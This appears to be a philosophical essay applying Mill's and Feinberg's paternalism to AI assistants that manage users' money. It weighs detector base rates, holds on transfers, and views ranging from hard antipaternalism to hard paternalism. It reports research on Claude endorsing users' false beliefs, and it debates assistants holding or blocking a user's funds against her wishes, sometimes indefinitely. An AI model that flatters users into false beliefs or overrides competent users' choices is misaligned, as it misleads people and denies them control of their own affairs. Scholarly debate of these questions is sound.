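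OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about warning signs in earlier conversations. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern. In difficult internal tests that spanned several conversations, OpenAI measured a 39 percent improvement in safe responses to suicide and self-harm. Without the starting rate, this figure does not show how many cases ChatGPT still misses, or how many ordinary users it treats with needless caution. The notes also cover only self-harm and harm to others, so they would not help ChatGPT recognize a manic investor.

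A finished product can also fail to act on explicit statements. In October, testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* openly discussed suicidal thoughts on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, and no alert arrived. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputes the findings.

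### Intoxication, coercion and incapacity

There is much less evidence about the other conditions on Feinberg's list. Weilnhammer's cases include substance use and neurocognitive disorders, but the chatbots were judging how soon someone needed care, not whether she could make a particular decision. Someone may need to see a doctor this week and still be able to manage her savings.

A user's messages give only weak evidence that they are drunk. Spelling correction and dictation hide clumsy typing, and many sober people send messages at three in the morning. Coercion may leave no trace, because an instruction such as "sell everything and buy this company" reads the same whether the user chose it or was forced to send it.

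*Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) identifies two kinds of user whose consent may mislead an assistant. One is under another person's control but states her decision firmly. The other has gradually handed her judgment over to the assistant and is content with that. The paper concludes that surface consent is not evidence of autonomy, and that an assistant should "never treat agreement as authorization".

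That rule goes too far. If a coerced user would give the same firm "yes" as a free one, the assistant cannot use it to tell them apart. But a free user has no other way to make her decision count, so an assistant that never accepted agreement as authorization could not place an order for anyone.

Xu and colleagues' advice to infer only what the response requires is more useful. An assistant does not need to diagnose psychosis to see that it should not endorse a user's belief about persecutors. It also does not need to decide whether the investor is drunk before showing her the order again with the possible loss beside it. Xu and colleagues would also let such judgments expire, so that a bad night in March does not affect how the assistant treats the investor in June. A lasting label stigmatizes users and gives others an excuse to override what they say about themselves.

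Asking about coercion can backfire. The investor cannot safely answer "Is somebody making you do this?" if her partner can see the screen. A waiting period for everyone who moves most of their savings might protect her better, because she could blame the delay on the rules. But it would also delay everyone who is moving their savings voluntarily.

### How many users show such signs

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07 percent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 percent have conversations containing explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's updates in February and May 2026 gave no newer estimates.

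These small percentages represent a large number of people. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that more than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week. If the earlier rates still held, about 630,000 of them would show possible signs of psychosis or mania each week, and about 1.35 million would show signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI cautions that because such conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the numbers considerably.

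*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. About one in 300 showed severe vulnerability, defined as severely compromised capacity, for example because the user is in an acute crisis. We can't compare this figure directly with OpenAI's figures, which count users rather than conversations.

When an assistant receives the investor's order, it needs to know what share of users who make *drastic* requests are impaired, which neither figure measures exactly. That share is probably higher than the share among all users, because mania, drink and despair all lead people to make drastic requests. The calculation below assumes it is 1 percent.

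### Why most of the flagged users would be fine

Suppose 10,000 users each make a drastic request, and 100 of them are impaired. A detector catches 90 percent of the impaired users and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. It flags 90 impaired users and 495 others, so only about 15 percent of the users it flags are impaired.

In general, if *r* is the share of people who are impaired, *s* the share of impaired people the detector catches, and *f* the share of the others it wrongly flags, then the chance that a flagged person is impaired is

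*r* × *s* / (*r* × *s* + (1 − *r*) × *f*).

OpenAI explains its own measurements the same way. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

Nearly everyone who steps onto Mill's bridge is unaware of the danger. If the figure is 95 in 100, an onlooker who seizes every traveller will be right 95 times in 100 without examining anybody. The table shows one detector applied to groups with different shares of nonvoluntary choices.

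| Group | Share whose choice is not voluntary | Share among those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone using an assistant in a week | 0.07% | 1.2% |
| Users making a drastic request | 1% | 15% |
| Users making a request that is usually a mistake | 10% | 67% |
| Travellers stepping onto the unsafe bridge | 95% | 99.7% |

The first row uses OpenAI's figure for psychosis and mania, and the figures in the other rows are invented. This is why Feinberg's presumption of nonvoluntariness suits a choice to take arsenic but not a choice to buy risky shares.

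A classifier that performs well in a test can still be wrong in most of the cases it flags if what it looks for is rare in actual use. *AI Psychosis* (2026) trained a classifier to recognize delusion-related posts on Reddit. In the test, it caught 88 percent of these posts, and 94 percent of the posts it flagged were delusion-related. But the study had deliberately collected large numbers of delusion-related posts. The reported figures imply that the classifier wrongly flagged about 2 percent of the other posts. If it made errors at the same rates where only 7 posts in 10,000 were delusion-related, roughly 3 percent of its flags would be correct.

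A developer therefore needs to know how often a detector flags unaffected people. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) notes that most evaluations do not report the shares of affected and unaffected people classified correctly at clinically meaningful thresholds. The false-positive rate may well be higher than the assumed 5 percent, given how often the chatbots overstated the urgency of Weilnhammer's milder cases.

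The detector is much better at identifying people who are not impaired. Of the 9,415 users it does not flag, only 10 are impaired, or about one in 940. An assistant would have good reason to carry out their requests without asking further about their state of mind.

A second check can help with the users it flags. Before any check, the odds that a user is impaired are 1 to 99. Impaired users are 18 times as likely to be flagged as other users (90 percent against 5 percent), so a flag raises the odds to 18 to 99. If the assistant then asked a question that separated the two groups equally well, an answer that suggested impairment would multiply the odds by 18 again, to 324 to 99, or about a 77 percent chance of impairment.

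That calculation assumes the two checks make mistakes independently. They probably would not, because a sober investor who writes excitedly could set off both. Asking again the next morning is a more independent check for drunkenness, which will have worn off by then, but not for mania, which may last for weeks.

### How sure an assistant should be

Whether a 15 percent chance of impairment justifies stepping in depends on what the step costs the other 85 percent. The rule that follows is an illustration and not Feinberg's own. Let *p* be the chance that the choice is not voluntary enough, *H* the harm that the step would avert if it is not, and *C* the wrong of obstructing the choice if it is. Stepping in does more good than harm on average when

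*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*,

which is the same as

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

Suppose *H* is 100. If the step is an overnight delay with a *C* of 10, the assistant should impose it when *p* is above 10/110, or about 9 percent. If the step is a single question with a *C* of 1, the threshold falls to 1/101, or about 1 percent. A block that lasted for weeks might have a *C* of 50, which gives a threshold of about 33 percent. A flagged investor's *p* is 15 percent, so by this rule the assistant may question her or hold her order overnight, but it may not block the order for weeks.

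*H* is the harm the step averts, which may be much smaller than the harm the user faces. If questioning would change the mind of only one impaired user in ten, it averts a tenth as much harm as a measure that stops them all. *H* then falls from 100 to 10, and the threshold for asking rises from 1 percent to 9 percent. A question that hardly anyone heeds is therefore hard to justify, even though it burdens the user little.

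Developers make a related choice when they decide how sensitive a detector should be. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) used a language model to score about 391,000 messages from 0 to 10 on how well they matched various descriptions. The cutoff for a match was usually seven, but it was nine for messages about harm, to reduce false matches. That suited a descriptive study, but an assistant deciding whether to offer a helpline number would do better with a lower cutoff for grave harms, since an unneeded number barely inconveniences a user. Claude already displays such numbers in a banner, which Anthropic supplies through the crisis-support organization ThroughLine.

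### Why believers in sovereignty reject the weighing

A believer in personal sovereignty would object to *C* itself, because the formula treats obstructing a voluntary choice as a harm that enough benefit to somebody else can outweigh. In the example, it justifies delaying 495 people whose choices are voluntary to protect 90 whose choices are not, since 90 × 100 is 9,000 and 495 × 10 is only 4,950. None of the 495 gains anything from the delay. If a woman has a right to decide what to do with her savings, it is hard to see why she should lose that right, even overnight, because other people who write as she does are ill.

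The formula also places no limit on what a large enough harm can justify. If *H* is 10,000 and *C* stays at 10, the threshold is just under 0.1 percent. An unflagged user's chance of being impaired is slightly above that, so the assistant would have to delay even users the detector had cleared. Grill's repair of soft paternalism similarly let a large enough loss override nearly any choice.

Somebody also has to choose the numbers, and a developer who sets *C* at 10 has decided how much a stranger's control over her own money matters. Most people who believe in personal sovereignty think nobody else may decide that for her.

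These are good objections to using the formula for everything, but refusing to weigh at all would rule out seizing the traveller at Mill's bridge. If obstructing a voluntary choice were infinitely bad, we would have to be 100 percent certain that his choice was not voluntary, and we never could be, since he might know the bridge is unsafe and have a rescue boat waiting. Anyone who permits the seizure accepts some risk of obstructing a person who knows what he is doing. A hard antipaternalist might say that the traveller would consent to that risk. Most travellers probably would, but we would then be estimating whether he would consent instead of whether his choice is voluntary.

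Soft paternalists can use the formula in a narrower way that fits Feinberg's view. They could use it to decide when an assistant may *check* a choice, by asking a question or holding an order briefly, but not whether a choice that has passed the check may stand. If the investor answers calmly the next morning and still wants the shares, the assistant places her order, however large *H* is. This protects her final decision, although some people who were choosing freely still have to wait a night.

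### When the assistant has distorted the choice

Unlike the person watching the bridge, the assistant may have helped to produce the belief it is examining. The calculations so far leave out this possibility. Suppose the investor has discussed her company with the assistant every evening for three weeks. It has told her that she has a rare gift for spotting winners and that the company's success is certain. When she orders the shares, she is relying partly on what it told her.

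Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, tried to count conversations like these. They looked for three ways in which a conversation with Claude could leave users worse able to run their own lives:

- it could give them false beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion;
- they could hand their moral judgments over to Claude, for example by asking it whether a partner is a bad person;
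- they could hand over decisions or actions that ought to reflect their own values, for example by sending a break-up message that Claude had written.

A small Claude model screened out conversations where none of this was likely, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest from none to severe. Its ratings were within one level of a human rater's more than 95 percent of the time. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because it counts "none" and "mild" as agreement. The researchers say their figures are not precise estimates.

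Severe cases were rare. Severe potential for false beliefs, the most common of the three, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1 percent of those on software.

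These figures measure potential, because a transcript rarely shows what a user did next. But in 0.048 percent of conversations, the researchers found signs that users had adopted a false belief. Some of those users ended relationships, moved house or confronted supposed conspirators. Usually the user proposed the belief, Claude endorsed it emphatically, and the user built on the endorsement.

Users tended to like these conversations. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users had adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average only where users showed signs of having acted, or judged someone, against their own values. These users often said they regretted it.

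The ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a franker reply. But they still show that a developer should not treat a user's approval as evidence that an assistant has left her judgment intact, because a user who believes something false has no reason to be dissatisfied. Training that rewards approval may not correct the problem either. The researchers wrote 360 prompts to elicit distorting responses and used a standard preference model, which scores responses during training, to choose among up to 32 answers to each. Choosing the highest-scoring answers did not much change how common distorting responses were.

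For soft paternalists, the investor's order is less voluntary if she took the assistant's praise as an expert finding. It may be voluntary enough if she knew she was asking for encouragement and treated the praise that way. Mill's principle also applies differently if the assistant's false statements led her to buy, because she is then not solely responsible for her loss, and preventing it partly means stopping the developer from harming her. The assistant therefore owes her more than an ordinary warning. Before placing the order, it should tell her which of its earlier statements were wrong and why, and ask whether she still wants to buy.

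This gives the assistant no right to keep her from buying once she has understood the correction. Otherwise a developer could gain power over its users by misleading them first. The correction should also be limited to facts. Sharma and colleagues warn that an assistant that replaces the user's value judgments with its own risks disempowering her, even if it means well. The assistant can withdraw its claim that the company is certain to succeed, but she still decides whether a small chance of being rich is worth $200,000.

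She may not believe the correction after three weeks of hearing the opposite. She would then resemble Feinberg's traveller who calls the warning a lie, except that the assistant gave her the reason to distrust the correction. Repeating it is unlikely to help much, so it would be better to show her the company's accounts or suggest that she speak to a financial adviser. A developer could also have a separate model read the conversation from the beginning, since it would be more likely to notice a problem than an assistant that had endorsed her belief twenty times.

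## Six versions of one request, judged by each view

Suppose Ruth keeps $60,000 in cryptocurrency in a digital wallet that an AI assistant manages for her. The money is her own, she has a steady job, and nobody depends on her. The assistant has the only key, so if it holds back a transfer, it stops Ruth as surely as the onlooker stops the traveller at the bridge. Nobody can reverse a cryptocurrency transfer, so any intervention has to come before it.

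Her request could come in six versions:

1. Out of reach: Ruth has scheduled a transfer to what she believes is her new wallet. Five minutes before it runs, the assistant discovers that the address belongs to a computer program that cannot pay coins out again, so she will lose them all. She is on a plane with her phone off.
2. Present: the address is the same, but Ruth is at her screen.
3. Unconvinced: the assistant has told her about the address. She replies that the assistant is mistaken and the address works. It does not.
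4. Risky token: she wants to spend the $60,000 on a newly issued token. She knows that it has about one chance in ten of being worth five times as much in a year, and that otherwise it will be worth nothing.
5. Possible mania: she wants the same token, but she has sent forty messages since midnight. She writes that she has hardly slept for four days and has found the secret pattern behind all prices.
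6. Protest: she wants to send the coins to an address from which, as she knows, nobody can ever recover them. She means to destroy them publicly, as a protest against financial speculation.

The table gives the strongest step each view allows and, if that step lasts, what ends it. Some entries for Mill are conjecture because the bridge passage does not cover every version.

| | Mill | Feinberg | Hard antipaternalist | Hard paternalist |
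|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Out of reach | Hold until she has the warning | Hold until she understands | Hold until she has the warning | Hold until she understands |
| 2. Present | Warn, then do as she says | Warn, and hold until she understands | Warn, then do as she says | Warn, and hold until she understands |
| 3. Unconvinced | Argue, then (probably) send | Hold for as long as she disbelieves the warning | Argue, then send | Hold, for good if necessary |
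| 4. Risky token | Warn, then buy | Warn, then buy | Warn, then buy | Usually buy; block if that is clearly better for her |
| 5. Possible mania | Hold while she is plainly unable to reflect | Hold to find out; go on holding if she is manic | Buy, unless she is plainly incompetent | Hold until she recovers, perhaps longer |
| 6. Protest | Argue, then send | Ask why, then send | Send | Send or block, depending on what the protest is worth |

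### The dead address

When Ruth is on the plane, her case matches Mill's bridge almost exactly. The assistant has checked the address, the loss is certain, and there is no time to warn her. She wants the coins in her new wallet, and this transfer would not put them there. Feinberg would hold the transfer because she does not know what she is doing. A hard antipaternalist would hold it because she would surely agree to the delay, and a hard paternalist would hold it simply because a few hours' wait saves her $60,000.

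If she is at her screen, a warning will nearly always be enough, since hardly anyone will use an address after learning that coins sent there are lost. But the assistant has to give her time to read the warning before the coins are sent, so even Mill's rule requires a short pause.

An assistant could send Ruth's coins unless she objects, hold them unless she confirms, or refuse to do anything else until she answers. If she walks away without answering, holding them is the best default here, because almost nobody who sends money to a new wallet wants to lose it. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, discusses a similar choice for an employer with a pension plan. The employer can enrol people unless they object, leave them out unless they ask to join, or make them choose before they do anything else. Koralus notes that one could call even the last option coercive, since it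 keeps employees from working until they have filled in the form.

### The risky token

Mill, Feinberg and the hard antipaternalist would all let Ruth buy the token. In *On Liberty*, Mill says that how people spend their income, once they have met their obligations, "must rest with their own judgment". He also thinks they should be free to gamble in their own homes or each other's.

Feinberg describes the perfectly rational person of economic theory, who ranks all his goals, avoids impulsive decisions, and "diversifies his investments to guard against unforeseen disaster". Ruth is not like that, and Feinberg denies that anyone may force her to be. Some people prefer excitement to security, even if they lose in the end. Feinberg separates *irrational* choices, made by people too impaired to be responsible for them, from *unreasonable* ones, which competent people make and others think foolish.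 He had noted in 1971 that one unreasonable choice is weak evidence that a person is irrational in general. So the purchase by itself gives the assistant no reason to doubt Ruth's state of mind.

A hard paternalist would calculate how much she is likely to lose. The token gives her a one-in-ten chance of $300,000, so on average it will leave her with $30,000. Blocking the purchase would therefore save her $30,000 on average, but it would also take away her chance of a fortune and her control over her own savings. If she has a job and years to recover, the block would probably do her more harm than good. If she were about to retire on the money, a hard paternalist might block the purchase for as long as she wanted the token.

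The answer changes somewhat if the token was the assistant's idea. Mill generally thinks that if people are allowed to do something, others are allowed to advise them to do it. But he hesitates over advisers who make their living by encouraging something harmful, such as the keeper of a gambling house. He does not decide whether the law should punish the keeper, though he accepts restrictions on dealers in alcohol because they profit from drunkenness. If the developer earns a 2 percent commission, it makes $1,200 from Ruth's purchase, and Mill's reasons for leaving her alone do not apply to the developer. The assistant should at least tell her about the commission.

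Ruth might also be unhappy without being ill. Suppose she writes that all her friends have grown rich, that she feels like a failure, and that this token will surely put things right. *Adaptive Capitulation* calls this pattern "external locus grievance". It combines distress from comparing oneself with others, a request for confirmation, and the belief that getting something external will cure the distress. On Feinberg's view, envy does not make her choice involuntary, since people can freely buy things out of envy. But she has asked the assistant to agree with something it has no reason to believe. It should tell her that it doesn't know whether money would make her feel better, and then buy the token if she still wants it.

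### When Ruth does not believe the warning

Feinberg would treat Ruth like the traveller who calls the warning about the bridge a lie. However stubborn she is, she has not chosen to lose her coins, so the assistant may hold them. A hard paternalist finds this the easiest of the disputed cases, because the transfer would bring her nothing. A hard antipaternalist would send the coins, because she is a competent adult who has heard the facts and is now responsible for her own mistake.

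Mill is harder to place. His reason for seizing the traveller still applies, because Ruth does not desire to lose the coins. But he allows force only when nobody can give a warning, and Ruth has been warned. He also makes each person the final judge of such matters, so he would probably send the coins after arguing with her. In *On Liberty* he lists "advice, instruction, persuasion, and avoidance" as the only ways society may express disapproval of conduct that concerns only the person himself. "Avoidance" does not cover an assistant that declines for Ruth's good, because Mill means people who keep their distance "for their own good".

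Feinberg would override a disbeliever only when the danger is close to certain, and an assistant can easily overestimate how certain it is. Even if 99 in every 100 of its warnings about addresses are correct, Ruth's insistence makes this one less likely to be correct. Most people who receive a correct warning check the address and cancel, while people who know that the warning is wrong tend to insist.

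Suppose that 990 of an assistant's 1,000 warnings are correct and 10 are mistaken. If 2 percent of users insist after a correct warning and 90 percent insist after a mistaken one, about 20 people will insist wrongly and 9 rightly. So when a user insists, the assistant is wrong nearly one time in three. Its error rate will be much higher among users who insist whenever people who are right insist much more often than people who are wrong. An assistant that relied on its general accuracy would wrongly keep many people from their own money. It should check again, using whatever Ruth has told it, before it treats the danger as certain.

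The assistant can also offer a cheap test, which the policeman at the bridge can't. Ruth can send $10 first. If it turns up in her new wallet, the assistant was wrong and should send the rest. If it doesn't, she learns that the assistant was right and loses only $10. Xu and colleagues advise a system to "invite verification" when a user may hold a false belief, and a test transfer does that. On Feinberg's view, the assistant could require the test before sending the rest, whereas a hard antipaternalist would let it only suggest the test.

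If Ruth refuses the test, Feinberg's view lets the assistant hold her savings for as long as she disbelieves the assistant, which could be for ever. A tolerable compromise would be for the assistant to decline to make the transfer but give her the key so that she can make it herself. This would be a poor compromise at a bridge, where a mistake can kill. It is easier to defend when the loss is money, which Feinberg counts among the harms that people can often repair, and when the assistant may be wrong.

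### When Ruth may be manic

If Ruth is manic, Mill's exception for people too excited to reflect fits her well, and it applies for as long as the mania lasts. But the assistant knows only that she may be manic, and Mill gives no procedure for doubtful cases.

Feinberg lists mania and depression among the moods that can distort a choice, and he allows a short interference to find out whether mania has done so. *Medical Education* (2004), an article in the American Medical Association's ethics journal, likewise holds that if it is unclear whether a patient about to harm herself is competent, interfering to find out seems appropriate and is perhaps even a duty.

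Unlike a doctor, though, an assistant cannot examine the patient that afternoon. It can ask Ruth how she has been sleeping, compare her messages with those she wrote last month, and suggest that she see a doctor, but it may still be unsure afterward. If its hold ends only when somebody has resolved the doubt, the hold may never end.

Feinberg's presumption about the man with the axe suggests an answer. It stands until evidence overturns it, so unresolved doubt counts against the man. Buying a risky token creates no such presumption, because plenty of calm people do it. The assistant's only reason for holding Ruth's order is that it needs more information. Once it has asked its questions, waited a night or two and learned nothing more, it no longer has a reason to wait and should buy the token.

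This result is uncomfortable because mania can last for weeks, so some people in Ruth's position will lose their savings. The alternative is that a software company keeps a woman from her own money indefinitely because of how she writes. If the evidence were clearer, for example if she wrote that the token was speaking to her or her doctor confirmed that she was manic, Feinberg would have the assistant continue the hold until she recovered.

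The assistant could also divide the order. Since Feinberg requires less voluntariness when less is at stake, Ruth's choice may be voluntary enough for a $3,000 purchase but not for a $60,000 one. The assistant could buy $3,000 worth right away and hold the other $57,000 while it asked its questions. If she turned out to be well, most of her order would be a day or two late. A hard antipaternalist would still object to the delay.

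Hard antipaternalists accept that severe mania can make someone incompetent, but they disagree with Feinberg about what to presume when someone's competence is in doubt. They would presume that Ruth is competent until there are plain signs that she is not.

Hard paternalists would hold the order for as long as she might be manic. If she recovered and still wanted the token, they would ask again whether blocking the order was better for her overall. They could also consider telling her family, but would have to weigh the harm of exposing her illness.

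Much of this disagreement disappears if Ruth has planned ahead. Suppose she has been manic before and, while she was well, told the assistant to hold any large order for a week if she stopped sleeping. Feinberg and Glod both accept protection that people have asked for in advance. Mill would want her to be able to cancel the instruction, and she could do so whenever she was well. The assistant should ask users for such instructions when it first takes charge of their money.

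### When Ruth wants to destroy the coins

Ruth could protest by sending the coins to the same address she mistook for her new wallet. The transfer and the loss would be the same in both cases, but Feinberg would stop her when she disbelieves the warning and let her go ahead when she is protesting. The only difference is that when she is protesting, she knows what will happen and wants it.

Mill would argue with Ruth and then send the coins, because she wants the outcome she is being warned about. His argument about slavery does not apply, since without the $60,000 she will be poorer but as free as before to make other choices.

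Because most people do not want to destroy their savings, Feinberg would let the assistant ask Ruth why she does. A protest is an intelligible reason, since people have long given things up to make a point. Ruth may be furious, but Feinberg doubts that a decision to stop doing favours for someone who has wronged us is involuntary just because we made it in anger. Anger is a normal motive for a protest, so it does not suggest that Ruth's choice isn't her own. On his view, the assistant should send the coins once she has answered. In a note to his 1971 article, Feinberg sides with a reading of Mill that gives a person an absolute right "to go to hell on his own".

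The protest itself could rest on a mistake. Arneson points out that a factual error can sustain a person's desire as well as their choice of means to satisfy it. Suppose Ruth is really protesting because an exchange froze its poorest customers' accounts, and she doesn't know that the exchange unfroze them yesterday. A soft paternalist may hold the transfer long enough to tell her. She may still want to go ahead, perhaps because the exchange never apologized.

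A hard antipaternalist would send the coins without asking Ruth about her reasons. A hard paternalist would have to judge how much the protest matters. Under Hanna's test, an intervention must serve the person's best interest overall, which includes Ruth's interest in living by her convictions. If her cause is serious, that interest could outweigh $60,000. If it were trivial, such as a protest against the exchange's new logo, a hard paternalist might block the transfer, and nothing Ruth could learn would end the block, because she already knows all the facts.

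This is the hard paternalist's least attractive verdict, because it makes the assistant's developer a judge of which causes deserve a sacrifice. If the developer sells cryptocurrency services, it would be judging a protest against its own business.

Feinberg rejects the proposal to avoid the problem by limiting personal sovereignty to the choices that shape a life, such as marriage, religion and career. That limit would exclude both wearing a seat belt and transferring coins. He thinks any such line would be arbitrary, and that the same act can be trivial to one person and central to another. Most motorcyclists who ride without helmets do so for comfort, but some see the helmet as a symbol of everything they ride to escape. Similarly, sending $60,000 to a dead address may be a clerical error for one user and the most important thing another does that year.

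### What ends a hold

A hold can end in three ways:

- When she is informed: if Ruth lacks a fact, the assistant must stop holding as soon as she understands it. On the hard antipaternalist's view, no hold on a competent adult may last longer than this.
- When the doubt is resolved: if her state of mind is in question, Feinberg's hold ends when the assistant learns that she is well, or when it has no reasonable way left to find out. If it learns that she is manic, the hold ends when she recovers.
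- Possibly never: Feinberg's hold on the unconvinced Ruth lasts as long as her disbelief, and a hard paternalist's block lasts as long as it is better for her than the alternative.

A fixed waiting period matches none of these, because it ignores what the assistant learns in the meantime. If the assistant imposes a three-day hold and Ruth's doctor confirms the next morning that she is well, Feinberg would have the assistant buy the token that morning. A hold on the transfer to the dead address, however, should not expire at midnight and let her coins be lost just because her plane was late. A time limit is still useful as a backstop when the doubt is about her state of mind, because it prevents the assistant from delaying indefinitely while it remains in doubt.

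Holds that may never end need a way to appeal to a person. A human reviewer could have the power to release Ruth's coins, just as the board could exempt Feinberg's mystic. Without a reviewer, Ruth will look for the words that get the coins released. *Adaptive Capitulation* warns that overly restrictive responses invite people to work around them, and she only has to write "I know they will be lost. It's a protest."

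### What recent writers on AI propose

Few writers on AI seem to have applied Mill's or Feinberg's tests to particular decisions by an assistant. Grossmann discusses Feinberg's definition of soft paternalism, but does so to study rules that people make for one another. Several recent proposals address when an assistant may resist its user, and they can be applied to Ruth's case.

Laukkonen and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, cite *On Liberty* and ask when an AI system may "constrain, redirect or resist" a user's stated or short-term preferences for the sake of longer-term flourishing. They also ask what should happen when the system's view of a user's long-term good conflicts with the user's own, and who, if anyone, has the standing to define flourishing. They mention individuals, communities, companies and democratic institutions as candidates.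 They leave these questions open and say that purely technical answers won't settle them.

Their question about resisting preferences is several questions, because Ruth's requests raise different problems. When she is wrong about the address, the assistant can stop her without a view about what is good for her, since she wants the coins in her new wallet. When she knowingly buys the token, stopping her does require such a view. When she may be manic, the assistant has to ask whether the preference is really hers. A single rule for all three would be too strict about the token or too lax about the address.

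Laukkonen and colleagues also want models to show how unsure they are, point out trade-offs and invite reflection, because people, cultures and scientists all revise their ideas of what is good for us. That is good advice about the token but would be bad advice about the dead address, where the assistant should tell Ruth plainly that she will lose everything.

Xu and colleagues come closer to Feinberg, although they cite neither him nor Mill. Their account of autonomy is about the "authorship" of a decision, meaning whether it is the user's own. They would judge this by whether she had real alternatives, whether her reasons were hers, and whether she was able to disagree. Ruth's protest passes easily, and so does her refusal to believe the warning, since nobody pushed her into it. Xu and colleagues would instead treat that refusal as a problem about belief and have the assistant put accuracy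 before agreement, whereas Feinberg uses a single test, voluntariness, for both the protest and the refusal.

Their safeguards are useful but incomplete when the user may be manic. They want a system to treat her account of herself as evidence and not as a symptom, to let her dispute its assessment in a way that affects what it does, and to prefer reversible measures. That preference favours a short hold, since the assistant can lift a hold but cannot recall a payment. But a hold can also do permanent harm if the price rises while she waits. They say that assessments should expire, but not how soon. They also admit that their proposals go beyond what current systems can reliably do.

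Koralus is closer to Mill. Koralus argues that people who refuse help from AI may be overwhelmed by complicated choices, while people who accept it may end up with an "autocomplete for life" that makes their choices for them. Large-scale nudging by AI could turn soft paternalism, in Sunstein's sense, into "a kind of soft totalitarianism". Koralus would have assistants ask Socratic questions that help users reach their own judgments.

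For the risky token, asking questions may well be better than a warning. Ruth already knows the odds, but she may not have asked herself what she would do with $300,000, or how she would feel in a year with nothing. Questions are much less useful when she is on a plane, and they may not help her much if she is manic.

A question can also steer someone's choice, as "Are you sure you want to throw your savings away?" does, but Koralus does not think questions have to steer. Experimenters have had to work hard to find wordings that reliably change people's choices, and for many decisions one fair wording produces much the same results as another. An assistant can therefore usually ask Ruth what she hopes to gain from the token without hinting at a preferred answer.
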